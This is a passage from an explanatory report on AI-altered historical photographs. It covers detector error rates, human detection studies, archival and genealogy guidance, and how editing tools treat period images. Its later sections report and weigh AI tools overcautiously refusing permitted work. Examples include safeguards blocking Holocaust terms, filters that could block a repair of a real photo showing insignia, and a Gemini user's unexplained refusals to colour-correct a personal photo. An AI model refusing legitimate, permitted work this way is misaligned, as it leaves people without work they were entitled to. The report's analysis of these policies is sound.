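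Detectors can also misjudge black-and-white pictures. *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) compared the scores from six detectors before and after converting colour images to grey. One detector became slightly more likely to flag real photographs, two became more likely to accept fakes, and only one kept its accuracy. Compression, resizing and rotation also shifted the scores, and no detector was immune to all of them. The training data is a likely cause. If the real photographs in it are compressed and the fakes are not, a detector can learn to treat compression as a sign of a real photograph. The test only removed colour, so it doesn't show what happens when someone adds colour to an old print.

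The evidence on compression is mixed. Compression made little difference to the detectors that Pandolfini and colleagues tested, which were trained on repeatedly compressed images. But *TextRich* (2026) reports that JPEG compression badly weakened the strongest detector's performance on posters and other images full of text. Someone who uploads an old advertisement to a commercial checking site usually cannot know how the developers trained its detector.

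### Real photographs with invented detail

*Learning to Falsify* (2026) proposes that detectors classify a picture as fake if any region of it is fake. This rule may suit news photographs, but like an AI watermark, it doesn't distinguish repaired pictures from invented ones.

Detectors can also react to processing that a viewer wouldn't notice. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) reports that one detector flagged 91% of real photographs as fake after part of an image model had compressed and rebuilt them, with no edits requested. Because many AI editors process the whole picture this way, a detector may flag even a gentle restoration.

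Detectors can also classify altered images as real. Yu and colleagues included a picture in which AI had reconstructed blurry footage and added clear details of a face and clothing that the recording didn't contain. All but one of the 24 detectors classified it as real.

Both "AI" and "real" are therefore misleading labels for a real photograph enhanced with AI. Unlike a single score, a comparison with the original shows which parts software invented, as with the wartime school prayer.

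### Why most flagged pictures may be genuine

As with people judging a feed of mostly genuine pictures, a detector's false alarms can outnumber its correct flags. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 old images are altered, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

altered images flagged: 200 × 0.90 = 180

unaltered images flagged: 9,800 × 0.05 = 490

share of flagged images that are altered: 180 / (180 + 490) = 180 / 670 ≈ 27%

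Nearly three in four of the flagged images are therefore unaltered. The table repeats the calculation with error rates from real tests. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports one of these tests, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught every AI portrait but also flagged 23% of the real ones.

| Detector | Altered images flagged, of 200 | Unaltered images flagged, of 9,800 | Share of flags that are right |
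|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Average conventional detector, Yu and colleagues | 55 | 1,137 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Yu and colleagues | 120 | 154 | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5, Kim and colleagues | 200 | 2,225 | 8% |

These rows are illustrations rather than a ranking, because the two tests used different pictures and neither used a collection of old photographs. The share of a detector's flags that are right also depends heavily on how many old pictures online are altered, which nobody knows. If half of the 10,000 pictures in the example were altered, the detector would flag 4,500 altered images and 250 unaltered ones, and 95% of its flags would be right.

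It makes sense to use detection software last, because a flag on a random picture from an archive is probably a false alarm. A flag is much stronger evidence of alteration if the picture also has no record of where it came from and shows clothing that is wrong for its date.

Asking a chatbot adds another uncertainty, because its answers can be inconsistent. Kim and colleagues gave 19 AI models the same task six times, with different example pictures each time. On average, a model changed its answer at least once for about a quarter of the portraits.

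### How well people do by eye

People's accuracy varies widely with the pictures they are shown. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, asked 1,664 adults to tell real portraits from ones that two AI models had made in July 2025. Participants were right 85% of the time, compared with 54% in Pavão's test, which used pictures chosen to be difficult. In the portrait test, accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties.

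Partly edited and recopied pictures are harder to detect. In a test by Nebioglu and colleagues, 153 people correctly judged pictures with AI-filled areas about 64% of the time. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, participants saw AI images that had been printed, scanned or rephotographed. They recognised only 42% of those showing everyday life and 29% of those showing subjects such as war and politics. After studying a few examples, they recognised 63% and 38%.

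That improvement suggests that practice helps, but tips about hands and garbled text describe the faults of particular models and go out of date when developers fix them. Kim and Kim warn that signs of older fakes may not apply to newer ones, and that reading a list of signs may help less than practising with feedback.

Genuine old photographs can show the same signs. A child who moved during a long exposure may have a smeared hand. People who looked for a painted appearance did slightly better on Kim and Kim's modern portraits, but many retouched or hand-coloured studio portraits from 1900 also look painted. Garbled lettering may mean only that someone used AI to sharpen a real advertisement, as readers suspected of the Volkswagen one.

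Knowledge of the period stays useful for longer. A health warning from the 1980s will always be wrong on an advertisement from the 1950s, although a forger can also research the period and avoid such mistakes.

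## What do archives, museums, film-makers and genealogists ask of people who use AI on old material?

Most professional guidance on using AI with old material recommends keeping the original and recording any changes, which makes an altered picture much easier to check. The professions disagree about which changes to allow, though, and few of them can make anyone comply.

### A call to action for libraries and archives

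The white paper by Murray and Sternfeld came out of the group that the Library of Congress started to explore C2PA. They wrote it in February 2026 for administrators who wonder what their institutions should do about AI. Murray and Sternfeld argue neither for nor against using AI, and they don't provide a manual. They group their recommendations under four "pillars":

- **Research and development:** test ways to document what AI does to an item, and include small historical societies as well as leading museums.
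- **Partnerships:** develop tools and standards together, so that institutions don't duplicate work.
- **Advocacy:** tell software companies and standards bodies what heritage institutions need.
- **Open distribution of results:** publish findings and failures as they happen, because a paper that spends a year in peer review may be out of date when it appears.

Advocacy has already had some effect. The group sent C2PA comments on the Content Credentials standard, and a later version incorporated them.

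Murray and Sternfeld base the white paper's case for urgency on trust. They thought that public scepticism about digital content had "not yet encroached upon heritage repositories". That was probably too optimistic, since the previous summer staff at the Auschwitz Museum had seen people call genuine photographs AI-generated. Six months later, the FADGI draft, to which Murray contributed, described users as increasingly doubtful about collections. Neither document includes figures on this scepticism.

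Murray and Sternfeld are more persuasive about why existing logs are not enough. A library's log of changes to a picture may be accurate, but people who come across a copy on social media never see the log. Content Credentials could carry some of that information with the file.

More documentation can also do harm. A note explaining how staff used AI to reconstruct a photograph, and what they assumed, may conflict with a donor's agreement or the wishes of the community in the picture. Murray and Sternfeld therefore want institutions to decide in advance what to publish and what to keep internal. For example, an archive could disclose that software filled in a torn corner but keep the technician's name in its own files.

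They also want people to stay involved in these decisions, because users may wrongly take a valid signature to mean that the institution endorses everything in the picture. A curator might notice, for example, that someone in a reconstruction is wearing the wrong uniform.

When Murray and Sternfeld presented the paper in April 2026, they captioned several slides "Image generated by Nano Banana". That short caption was probably enough, because nobody was likely to mistake an illustration of institutional capacity for historical evidence.

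### The federal draft's criteria and levels

FADGI's draft, which also contains the three grades of AI involvement, is closer to a checklist. It has six criteria:

1. **Awareness and engagement:** what information about authenticity and provenance the institution will keep, and who is responsible for it.
2. **Tamper evidence and resistance:** how staff would notice if someone changed that information.
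3. **Metadata binding and granularity:** whether a note describes a whole file or only part of it, and how the two stay connected.
4. **AI attribution:** how staff record what AI did.
5. **Substantiation:** what users can see and check, and what the institution has good reason to withhold.
6. **Interoperability and sustainability:** whether the information can survive a change of software or supplier.

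An institution can meet each criterion at one of four levels. The table shows the levels for AI attribution, with examples from an imaginary library that repairs photographs.

| Level | What FADGI asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | Identify where AI may affect items and decide what to record | Staff agree to log every generative repair |
| 2. Structure | Add AI to the existing log, including the action and the person or software responsible | An entry names the editor and says that it filled a corner |
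| 3. Standardize | Require purpose-built fields for details such as the model's version and the human involvement | Everyone uses the same fields and terms |
| 4. Validate and verify | Test whether the required information is present and supported by evidence, and keep a note of failures | A check finds ten repaired files with no model version |

A level 2 entry would have prevented the Liyang museum's confusion over the gravestone photograph. At level 4, FADGI wants institutions to distinguish between facts they have verified, statements by a named source, and information that nobody can check independently. If a donor says that she sharpened a portrait with ChatGPT, the archive can record this as her statement without vouching for it.

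Even level 4 mostly tests the documentation. A repair that added an invented child to the corner of an image could pass if its log was complete and accurate, and there would be no entry to test if nobody logged the repair. FADGI suggests that institutions also consider recording when no AI was involved, which would at least distinguish an untouched scan from one whose history is unknown.

FADGI describes the levels as stages in an institution's capacity, not steps towards more sophisticated technology. It also accepts that some institutions will do better to extend PREMIS than to adopt digital signatures. But its level 3 examples for AI attribution are all fields from the IPTC and C2PA standards, so the draft does not make clear whether a library with strict rules for its PREMIS entries would reach level 3 or stay at level 2.

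The draft has barely changed since August. Version 0.2, published on 8 September, only updated one web address, according to FADGI's *Tiered Community Recommendations for Content Authenticity and Provenance (TCR4CAP)* (2026). The comment period ended on 15 October, and FADGI's *About This Initiative*, last updated on 27 October, still lists the document as a draft.

### One repair in PREMIS and C2PA

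Suppose the library itself fills in the missing corner of its 1935 negative, working on a copy of the scan. In PREMIS, a repair is an "event", which staff link to "agents" (the people and software involved) and "objects" (the files). The table shows how staff could record the repair, with the C2PA equivalents that FADGI suggests.

| Information | PREMIS field and entry | C2PA equivalent |
|---|---|---|
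| What happened | `eventType`: image modification | An action, such as `c2pa.edited`, and a description |
| When | `eventDateTime`: 1 December 2026 | `dateTime` |
| AI software | `linkingAgentIdentifier`: the editor's identifier | `softwareAgent` |
| What AI did | `eventDetail`: AI-modified, missing corner filled | `digitalSourceType` |
| Human review | `linkingAgentRole`: human reviewer; `eventOutcomeDetail`: compared with the scan | The description and possibly an AI disclosure |
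| Source file | Linked object with the role "source": the master | An ingredient or earlier manifest |
| Modified file | Linked object with the role "outcome": the repaired copy | The file with the new manifest, which names its parent |
| Result | `eventOutcome`: accepted | The action appears in a successfully created manifest |
| Integrity | The file's checksum, a number for detecting changes | A hash and a signed claim |
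| Model details | Extra information about the agent or event | An AI disclosure |

FADGI calls this mapping an illustration and is consulting the committee that maintains PREMIS about a formal version. The entries above are also only examples, because PREMIS leaves much of the wording to the institution.

That freedom can make PREMIS entries hard to find later. One cataloguer might write "AI-modified" and another "generative fill", and a search for one phrase would miss entries that use the other unless the library had agreed on its terms. In C2PA, the source type comes from a fixed list, so a program can search for every picture with a generative edit.

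PREMIS is better than C2PA at recording work that the library rejected. If a reviewer discards a result because the editing tool changed a face, staff can log the failed attempt and the reason, which could stop a colleague from trying the same tool on the same portrait a year later. C2PA attaches its information to a finished file, so a discarded repair would normally leave no manifest.

A checksum in PREMIS can reveal accidental damage, but someone with enough access could replace both the picture and the checksum. A signed manifest makes this harder as long as the signing key is safe. The library may want both systems for a picture that might end up in court, but the PREMIS entry and a clear caption are probably enough for a school photograph on its website.

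### Museums and the choice not to use AI

Some of the most sceptical advice comes from *Coloniality, Collections and the Responsible Use of AI in Museums and Heritage*, a toolkit by Tidy, Smith and colleagues. Researchers from four British universities wrote it with the Royal Armouries Museum in Leeds, after a June 2024 workshop with 50 museum and heritage professionals. They focus on collections that museums acquired through colonial expansion.

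Tidy and colleagues reject universal rules and ask each institution to work out its own approach with the communities it serves. They insist that deciding not to use AI is a valid outcome, and that museums should protect that option for individual staff as well as the whole organisation. In a survey they cite, 73% of non-profit and grassroots organisations had no official guidelines on generative AI.

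They argue that AI reproduces the biases and gaps in its data, and that museum records of colonial objects often contain nothing from the communities the objects came from. Restoring a portrait from such a collection could combine both problems, because the model would fill in damaged clothing from its training data and the museum might have no description to check the result against. Repairing a scratch across an empty sky raises much less concern.

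Tidy and colleagues also object to virtual guides that imitate dead people, such as the video chatbot of Salvador Dalí at the Dalí Museum in Florida. They call the use of such likenesses "deeply problematic in terms of consent and respect", both for the dead and for their descendants. Repairing a portrait is less intrusive because the person's face is already in it. Adding a smile or making the portrait speak is closer to what the chatbot does. Some people photographed under colonial rule may not even have agreed to be photographed.

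A museum that doesn't use AI can still display AI-altered pictures, as the one in Liyang did, so it needs to ask lenders and donors what they have done to their pictures. The Trust in Archives Initiative's *AI Toolkit for Archives* (2026) includes due-diligence questions about authenticity, along with guidance on licensing and terms for describing AI-altered material. The toolkit is free, and its working groups plan to keep updating it.

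In the dispute over the Women's March display, the American Historical Association objected to altering an object chosen for exhibition. The same objection would apply to museums that restore photographs with AI. A museum could avoid the problem by hanging the unrestored photograph with the restoration beside it and a caption explaining which parts the software invented.

### Documentary film and the cue sheet

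Documentary makers have a particular reason to generate images, because they need something on screen even when no photograph of an event survives. Archival producers find, license and check old material for films. Some of them founded the Archival Producers Alliance in 2023, and it now has more than 300 members.

In the Archival Producers Alliance's *New Documentary Filmmaker Group Calls for Industry to Establish AI Guidelines*, members describe productions that used AI-generated historical voices without telling the audience. They had also seen AI-generated "historical" images used instead of available real ones. In PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*, the founders explain that such photorealistic images are in effect synthetic primary sources, which could damage viewers' trust.

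The Archival Producers Alliance does not reject generative AI, but it has published guidelines for documentary makers who use it. PetaPixel's *Guidelines Aim to Help Documentary Filmmakers Using Generative AI Tools* (2024) lists their four themes: the value of primary sources, transparency, the law, and the ethics of simulating people. The Alliance spent nearly 18 months on the guidelines and consulted lawyers, newsrooms and academics, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Archival Producers Alliance*. The Hollywood Reporter India's *As Documentary Producers Release Guidelines for Generative AI, a Multi-Year Initiative Begins* reports that documentary makers commented on a working version before the Alliance presented the guidelines at the Camden International Film Festival in September 2024.

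A later tool kit gives practical advice on applying the guidelines, including how to track synthetic material during production and list it in the end credits (Producers Guild of America, 2025). The Alliance also suggests keeping a cue sheet for AI material, like the ones productions keep for music. An editor who joins the project late could then check which shots were AI-generated before cutting them into an archival sequence.

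A dispute in April 2024 showed why such a list would be useful. The website Futurism reported that photographs in *What Jennifer Did*, a Netflix documentary about a Canadian murder case, had signs of AI manipulation, such as misshapen hands. Jeremy Grimaldi, an executive producer, told the Toronto Star that the photographs of Jennifer Pan were real and that the film-makers had altered the backgrounds to protect a source.

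Protecting a source is a good reason to alter a photograph, but it doesn't explain why viewers weren't told. A caption could have disclosed the changed background without identifying anyone. The producers could also have recorded the tool used on each picture in a cue sheet, which would have given critics more detail than a general assurance.

End credits are a weaker form of disclosure than captions. Viewers have to connect a line at the end with a picture they saw an hour earlier, and anyone who sees only a clip will miss the credit. A researcher who finds the clip in 20 years will need the cue sheet, which will help only if the production company has kept it and lets people see it.

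### The genealogists' three rules

The Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy, to which Mark Thompson and Steve Little belong, published its statement on images on 5 November 2025. Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy's *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Genealogy* (2026) reprints it. The statement covers historical photographs, pictures of dead people and images of records, whether AI modified them or generated them from nothing. It has three rules:

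1. Always attach a visible label that says the image was modified or generated.
2. Always cite the original source and state that the image was modified or generated.
3. Use the image as an illustration, and never to prove identity, time or place.

A minimal citation for Margaret Thompson's portrait would identify the photograph from around 1885 and indicate that someone had modified it. The Coalition encourages a layered citation that also records the process and the specific edits. Such a citation could name Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and list the three changes Mark Thompson requested. A reader who then looked up the original would discover that the brooch had disappeared.

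The third rule is the strictest because it applies even to good restorations. A family may frame a restored portrait or print it in a book, but to identify a regiment from a cap badge, they have to go back to the scan. The rule is easy for researchers to follow if they have the original, but it severely limits them when only the enhanced copy survives.

"Always label" may be too broad if it applies to removing a few specks of dust. In its milder general principles, the Coalition asks people to disclose AI use "as context requires" when it materially influences the content. Several bodies, including the National Genealogical Society and the Board for Certification of Genealogists, have endorsed those principles. Their endorsement explicitly excludes the Coalition's other material, so it doesn't cover the three rules for images.

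Labels and citations are of limited use for a picture that never had a source. Genealogy's Star's *Protecting Trust in Historical Images* (2025) gives the example of finding a "photo" of a great-great-great-grandmother who died in 1834, and shows how easily Adobe Firefly can generate one. The date exposes this fake because photographic portraits began around 1839, but the reader would need a label if she had died in 1864.

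### Two family-history sites

Find a Grave prohibits "AI-generated or digitally created images" on its memorial pages, saying they "are not real". The site also objects to physical alteration, and forbids photographs of headstones that someone has chalked or wire-brushed to make the lettering easier to read.

The wording clearly excludes a portrait invented from a prompt. It is less clear about a real photograph that someone repaired or coloured with AI, like the one Jen Shaffer found of her grandparents. Enforcement also depends on someone recognising the error and complaining. If a photograph is incorrect, the site tells users to contact the person who added it and to request removal only if they get no answer in a reasonable time.

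FamilySearch has no comparable ban. Its *Upload Guidelines and Policies* (2017) does not mention AI but forbids edits that make photographs "inaccurate, false, or misleading". Users have asked for more specific rules. In August 2026, AmberML1, who appeared to be answering for FamilySearch, wrote in lindsayanngermer1's forum discussion *Thoughts on AI* that the site had no policy restricting AI images. AmberML1 recommended mentioning any use of AI in the description, but called this only "polite and appreciated".

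Even people who help run the forum had been unsure. In June a moderator, sc woz, giving a personal opinion, defended a "current restriction" on AI images. Another user, Adrian Bruce, asked where the restriction was written, since the published guidelines didn't include one.

### Should family-history sites ban AI images or label them?

The confusion arose in *Please ban AI generated images*, a discussion JonoT started after someone uploaded an AI version of a photograph of JonoT's ancestors. JonoT argued that a real photograph is evidence of a moment in their lives, while the AI version is fiction, and that anyone who wanted such a picture could make one at home.

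Another participant pointed out that the image already had "AI enhanced" in its title. It therefore followed the advice FamilySearch would give in August, and probably met the Coalition's first rule too. The label had not satisfied JonoT, who thought the picture did not belong among a family's records at all.

The moderator argued for a ban on more practical grounds. People copy pictures without their captions, and even those who see a label may treat the image as proof. Nash's experiments with obvious fakes give this worry some support.

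Lindsayanngermer1 preferred labels to a ban because people are still learning to use these tools and some use them to repair real damage. A ban could remove honest, useful repairs. It might also encourage people to upload AI pictures without saying so, although nobody in these discussions had evidence of that.

Bruce raised the best objection to a ban on AI itself. Someone who uses a website to remove dust from a photograph may not know whether it uses AI, and so can't obey a rule that depends on knowing. Older software can also produce misleading pictures. Bruce saw little reason to dislike AI images more than a genuine First World War photograph that someone had attached to a man who died in the 1880s.

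Alan E. Brown, a forum administrator, proposed rules based on the type of change instead of the tool. Brown would allow people to remove dust, creases, tears and water stains, but not to add colour, facial expressions or people. These rules would be easier to follow and would also cover misleading edits made by hand. Tears are a difficult case because closing a thin one across a plain wall invents almost nothing, but replacing a torn-off corner may involve inventing a person.

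The moderator also suggested, as a compromise, that FamilySearch could accept an AI restoration if the uploader clearly labelled it and uploaded the original too. This would help later researchers most, because they could compare the two pictures without having to find the owner. FamilySearch would still need a way to keep the pictures together, because a visitor might download only the more attractive one.

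Another user, RTorchia, thought FamilySearch could simply enforce its existing rule. RTorchia gave the example of a weathered man of at least 80 whom someone had turned into a smooth-skinned, blue-eyed "Adonis", an image that would surely count as inaccurate. RTorchia also noted that the site already bans photographs of people kissing on the mouth, so it can hardly claim that it can't restrict pictures by content.

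Requiring the original seems the most useful of these proposals, combined with a ban on inventing portraits of named people. Families could still share repairs, and the rule wouldn't depend on moderators detecting AI. It would exclude people who have inherited only an enhanced copy, but the site could let them upload it with a note that the original is missing.

### Which rules are binding?

Most of the guidance is advice. The table compares what each source would allow and what it asks people to record.

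| Source | Allows | Rules out | What to record | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FADGI | AI repair and generation | No particular use of AI | What AI did and who or what was responsible | Draft advice |
| Tidy and colleagues | Uses that an institution has examined carefully | No fixed list | No fixed form | Advice |
| Archival Producers Alliance | AI images, with a preference for primary sources | No general ban | Synthetic material, in a cue sheet and the credits | Advice |
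| Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy | AI images as illustrations | Using them as proof of identity, time or place | The original source and the fact of modification | Advice |
| Find a Grave | Photographs that meet its rules | AI-generated and digitally created images | Not applicable to banned images | Binding on users |
| FamilySearch | AI images | Edits that make a picture inaccurate, false or misleading | Any use of AI, as a courtesy | The ban on misleading edits is binding on users; disclosure is advice |

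A person can follow one set of rules and break another. A properly labeled and cited AI portrait would satisfy the Coalition's image rules, but uploading it to Find a Grave would break the site's terms. The Coalition's general principles do require genealogists to comply with terms of service, so a careful member would check the site's terms before uploading.

A contract can make advice binding. A broadcaster could require a cue sheet before accepting a film, and an archive could license a photograph on condition that nobody alters it with AI. Such a condition works only if the archive is willing to enforce it, and Getty was not willing to in the case of the Women's March photograph. Archives may also be unable to set one for old photographs that are out of copyright and already online.

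FADGI also tells institutions to be aware of Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act and the California AI Transparency Act. The Article 50 requirements began applying to certain systems and content on 2 August 2026, according to Veridian Software's *AI Transparency Is Becoming Law. Provenance Is the Bigger Opportunity* (2026). Companies that provide generative AI must make relevant output identifiable by machines. An archive may learn from a machine-readable mark that a donated picture has been through an AI tool, but it will still need to ask the donor for the original.

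### What a small institution can afford

Murray and Sternfeld recognise that new systems for documenting authenticity can be complicated, labour-intensive and expensive to maintain. One of their examples is ARCHANGEL, a British project that tested whether a blockchain, a ledger that several institutions maintain together, could detect tampering in archives. The blockchain worked on a small collection of videos, but the platform limited the test to 256 minutes. Every participating institution would also need staff and equipment to keep the system running.

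A local history society doesn't need any of that. Murray and Sternfeld recommend, as a minimum, reading a few articles, asking colleagues or attending a workshop. They also suggest that neighbouring institutions meet informally to compare experiences. These steps are affordable, but nobody can learn from them alone what happened to a particular photograph.

The society could start by logging its repairs in a spreadsheet. Each row would give the names of the original scan and the altered copy, the date, the software, the change, and the person who checked it. FADGI asks for roughly these facts at level 2. If each row took five minutes, logging 200 repairs a year would take about 17 hours. A volunteer could do that, and the society could transfer the entries to PREMIS later.

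Digital signatures can wait, because FADGI says checks should be in proportion to the claim, the risk and the institution's resources, and it doesn't require outside verification even at level 4. A society that bought a signing service without understanding it could also come to depend on the supplier, and Murray and Sternfeld warn that such dependence might leave it unable to check or move its own information.

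The spreadsheet stays in the office, so the society should also put a short note and a link to the unaltered scan in the caption of every altered copy it publishes. The note might read, "Torn corner filled in with AI; the two figures on the right are invented."

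## What should editing tools do when they are given period material?

Volunteers can write a caption like that only if they know what the software changed, and its developers decided much of what it would change in advance. When someone uploads a torn photograph and asks for a repair, the tool may invent two figures, leave a gap or decline, depending on how the developers designed it.

People disagree about how editing tools should handle period material. Some put fidelity first and want the tool to change as little as possible, leaving a gap where the source holds no evidence. Others would let users do what they like with their own copies, as long as the tool discloses the changes. Still others want the tool to refuse requests for harmful content, even if the user intends to label the result. The table shows roughly what each position would mean for six requests.

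| Request | Fidelity first | Free choice with disclosure | Refusal of harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill a tear | Close thin tears and leave large gaps blank | Fill the gap and record it | No objection |
| Sharpen a blurred face | Leave it soft | Sharpen it and say that the detail is invented | Decline if the aim is to identify a suspect |
| Redraw unreadable small print in an advertisement | Leave it unreadable | Redraw it and say so | No objection, unless the new wording could help a fraud |
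| Remove a cigarette or a racist caricature | Keep both | Remove either and say so | Remove the caricature, or decline to process the picture |
| Repair a photograph showing Nazi insignia | Repair the damage and keep the insignia | Repair it and record the repair | Decline, or allow it for education and research |
| Add a person who was not there | Decline | Add the person and say so | Decline if the scene could defame or mislead |

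### Tears, faces and small print

The three positions barely differ over a thin tear across a plain wall, because the wall on either side leaves little doubt about what was there. A torn-off corner is harder. Only a blank patch leaves open what the corner showed, though developers might compromise by filling large gaps with background and never with people. If a child once stood there, invented pavement would remove the child from the scene.

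The best argument for fidelity is that a missing corner left blank stays blank in every copy of a photograph, whereas a screenshot can remove a label or signed edit history. One reply is that the family still has the original and doesn't need an archivist's standards for a picture on the mantelpiece. The woman in Wu and colleagues' study who added sunshine to an overcast day knew she was changing the picture. Refusing to fill the corner may also drive people to a less careful tool.

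This reply works well for a tear, since anyone who has seen the damaged print knows that software generated the corner. It works less well for a blurred face, because someone who asks a tool to sharpen a face probably believes that the detail is already in the picture and hasn't knowingly asked for new eyes and teeth. A tool could start with a softer enlargement, explain that a sharper face would be partly invented, and ask for other photographs of the same person before offering a sharper version.

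Refusal has a small role here too. An amateur historian might sharpen the face of a camp guard or a member of a lynch mob and then accuse the wrong man. But developers can't tell from a photograph why somebody wants a face sharpened, and refusing everyone would prevent many harmless repairs to family photographs. A warning not to identify anyone from the result seems a better response.

When the small print in an advertisement is illegible, the user may be able to find a legible copy and type in the wording. The tool can then set the words in matching type and record where they came from. Without such a copy, the model has to guess, which may be how "seat beaks" got into the Volkswagen advertisement.

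A collector who wants a crisp poster for the kitchen may not care about the wording but will find blurred text ugly. Graphic designers use grey lines or meaningless marks to stand in for text too small to read, a technique called greeking. On a restored advertisement, greeking would keep the look of the page without adding a wrong price or date.

### Cigarettes, caricatures and insignia

Suppose a museum shop wants to put a 1920s soap advertisement on a postcard. The picture shows a man with a cigarette and, in one corner, a racist caricature of a servant. Customers shouldn't have to look at an insult to their grandparents to buy a postcard, which is a reason to remove the caricature. But a seamless removal would make the manufacturer's advertising look kinder than it was, and a historian of racism would want to see the caricature. The cigarette offends fewer people, but a historian of tobacco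 would want to see it too.

The shop would do better to choose another advertisement, crop this one, or cover the caricature with a plain block and explain the block on the back of the card. A block hides the caricature as well as an invented background does, and viewers can see that something is missing. An editing tool could suggest a plain block whenever a user asks it to remove offensive content from an old picture.

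People who want tools to refuse harmful content might disagree about this advertisement. Some would have the tool refuse to process any picture containing a racist image, and others would be glad to see the image removed. Both policies would make it harder to restore the advertisement as it was.

The same problem arises with Nazi insignia. Suppose a family has a scratched photograph from 1938 of a grandfather wearing a Nazi Party badge. Refusing to repair the scratch would protect hardly anyone, because the photograph already exists and shows the badge. Removing the badge would do more damage, since his great-grandchildren might never learn that he had joined the party. A filter that checked only for swastikas in the finished picture could wrongly block the repair and allow the removal.

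*Fears history is being rewritten with AI technology* (Wise, 2025) quotes Victoria Grace Richardson-Walden, director of the Landecker Digital Memory Lab, which researches Holocaust memory and education. She said many AI models have safeguards that block terms such as "Hitler" or "Holocaust". If AI becomes a key source of information, she argued, heavily censoring the Holocaust but not other events could have devastating consequences, and "we risk making the Holocaust invisible."

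Her warning is about a possible future, and for now a student can still find genuine photographs of Auschwitz on the museum's website. It is also more about generating pictures than repairing them. An archive might reasonably accept a block on generating invented camp scenes, which the memorials have been asking platforms to remove, but strongly object to a block on repairing a real photograph.

Refusal is most justified when a label would do nothing to reduce the harm. Mykola Makhortykh told Wise about an AI image of Anne Frank in a bikini. Nobody would mistake it for a real photograph, and labeling it "AI-generated" would not make it less mocking. But filters based on words and symbols miss many of the images that do deceive people. A filter that blocks swastikas or corpses would have let through most of the hopeful camp scenes in Possin's sample.

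A tool would do better to judge what the edit adds than what the source already shows. Repairing the grandfather's lapel adds no propaganda, while putting a party badge on a man who never wore one could defame him. The drawback of this test is that a neo-Nazi could use the tool to polish an SS portrait for a poster. But he already has the portrait, and unless the developer could tell him apart from museums and families, refusing him would mean refusing them too.

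### A guest who missed the wedding

A bride asks an editing tool to add her late father to a wedding photograph. This is the best case for letting users decide what to edit, because she deceives nobody, the result may comfort her, and developers can't tell her what the picture should mean to her. Disclosing the edit seems enough, since everyone at the wedding knows he wasn't there.

An edited photograph may outlast everyone who knows it was edited. The Grant montage went unquestioned at the Library of Congress for decades. A note hidden in the file would help a great-grandchild only if it survived every copy and somebody thought to look for it.

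A tool could grant the bride's request and still protect the record by keeping her father on a separate layer, saving the unaltered photograph alongside the new one, and printing a short caption in the border. She might crop the caption off, but preventing that would require the tool to control what people do with their own pictures, which is a lot of control to impose to protect a family album.

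The same function can put public figures into scenes that never happened. When Wise's colleagues at the Australian news agency AAP tested several popular free image generators in April 2025, they quickly got a realistic "historical" picture of Hitler and Churchill warmly embracing. The models must therefore have allowed some requests involving Hitler, despite the safeguards that Richardson-Walden described.

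A rule against adding famous people to old photographs would stop some of these pictures and would rarely affect a family. It would also block obvious satire and miss an invented heroine such as the nurse at Ravensbrück, who had no famous face to recognise.

### How current tools behave

Adobe (2026) forbids users of its generative features to create hateful content that dehumanises a group, promote violent extremism, or spread deceptive content that could cause real-world harm. The rules have no exception for historical, educational or archival material. They do not confirm that repairing a caricature is different from creating one, though a curator could argue that it is. Adobe reserves the right to disable accounts for any violation, so a cautious archive might not risk the repair.

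The same rules forbid users to remove Content Credentials, which is close to the position of free choice with disclosure. Whether a picture gets credentials depends on the feature used. According to *AI Tool Guidelines*, a list from the Canadian photography association CAPA, Photoshop adds them after Generative Fill but not after the Spot Healing Brush or the Clone Stamp. A skilled user could remove a cigarette with any of these, but only Generative Fill would leave a record.

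The best-known cases of tools imposing present-day norms on the past date from early 2024. The Decoder's *Firefly follows Google's footsteps in creating AI images that distort historical reality* reports that Adobe's image generator produced pictures of Black soldiers in Nazi Germany and Black Founding Fathers of the United States. Semafor first reported the pictures, shortly after Google shut down the image tool in its Gemini app over similar results. The Decoder interprets the pictures as a sign of efforts to avoid racial stereotypes or create diversity.

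Those efforts make sense when someone asks for a picture of a doctor, because a model relying on its training data alone might show only white men. They cause errors when someone asks for a picture of a group whose membership is documented. These pictures came from typed descriptions rather than edits, but the same adjustment could affect a restoration if a model had to invent people for a missing part of a group portrait.

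Assuming that everyone in the past was white would be equally wrong. Wise describes a Facebook "history" page that showed Nancy Green, a formerly enslaved Black woman who became the face of Aunt Jemima pancakes, as white. A model that filled the gaps in First World War photographs with white faces would repeat the omission of colonial soldiers from the official films. Which faces would be accurate depends on the regiment, the town and the year, so a tool should ask the user for that information or leave the gap unfilled.

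Adobe replied that Firefly was not "meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events", according to The Decoder. That is a fair warning about an image generator, but it is less helpful to people who edit old photographs with the company's software, because those photographs show real events.

There is little reliable evidence about how often tools refuse to edit old pictures. In *Zero-Tolerance Policy on Photos Causes Silent Failure and Customer Churn*, a post on Google's developer forum, a paying Gemini user complained that the tool would not correct the colour of a personal photograph and failed to produce a picture of the gunfighter Doc Holliday with a shotgun at the O.K. Corral. It gave no reason in either case. The user later wrote that the editing problem had cleared up within 48 hours and was probably due to an update, so it may have been a fault rather than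 a policy.

The user mainly wanted an immediate explanation of each refusal, which mattered more to them than looser rules. That request was sensible in either case. Someone who knows that a filter reacted to a weapon can crop it out or use another tool instead of guessing what went wrong.

It is also unclear how often editing tools remove offensive details that nobody asked them to change. The best-documented silent changes, such as the loss of Margaret Thompson's brooch, look like technical accidents. To test whether tools remove offensive details in particular, researchers could upload period advertisements containing cigarettes, caricatures and insignia such as swastikas, ask only for the removal of scratches, and count which details disappear. They would need to do the same with similar pictures containing harmless details, because a tool that loses details by accident will sometimes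 lose offensive ones too.

### Showing the guesswork before the edit

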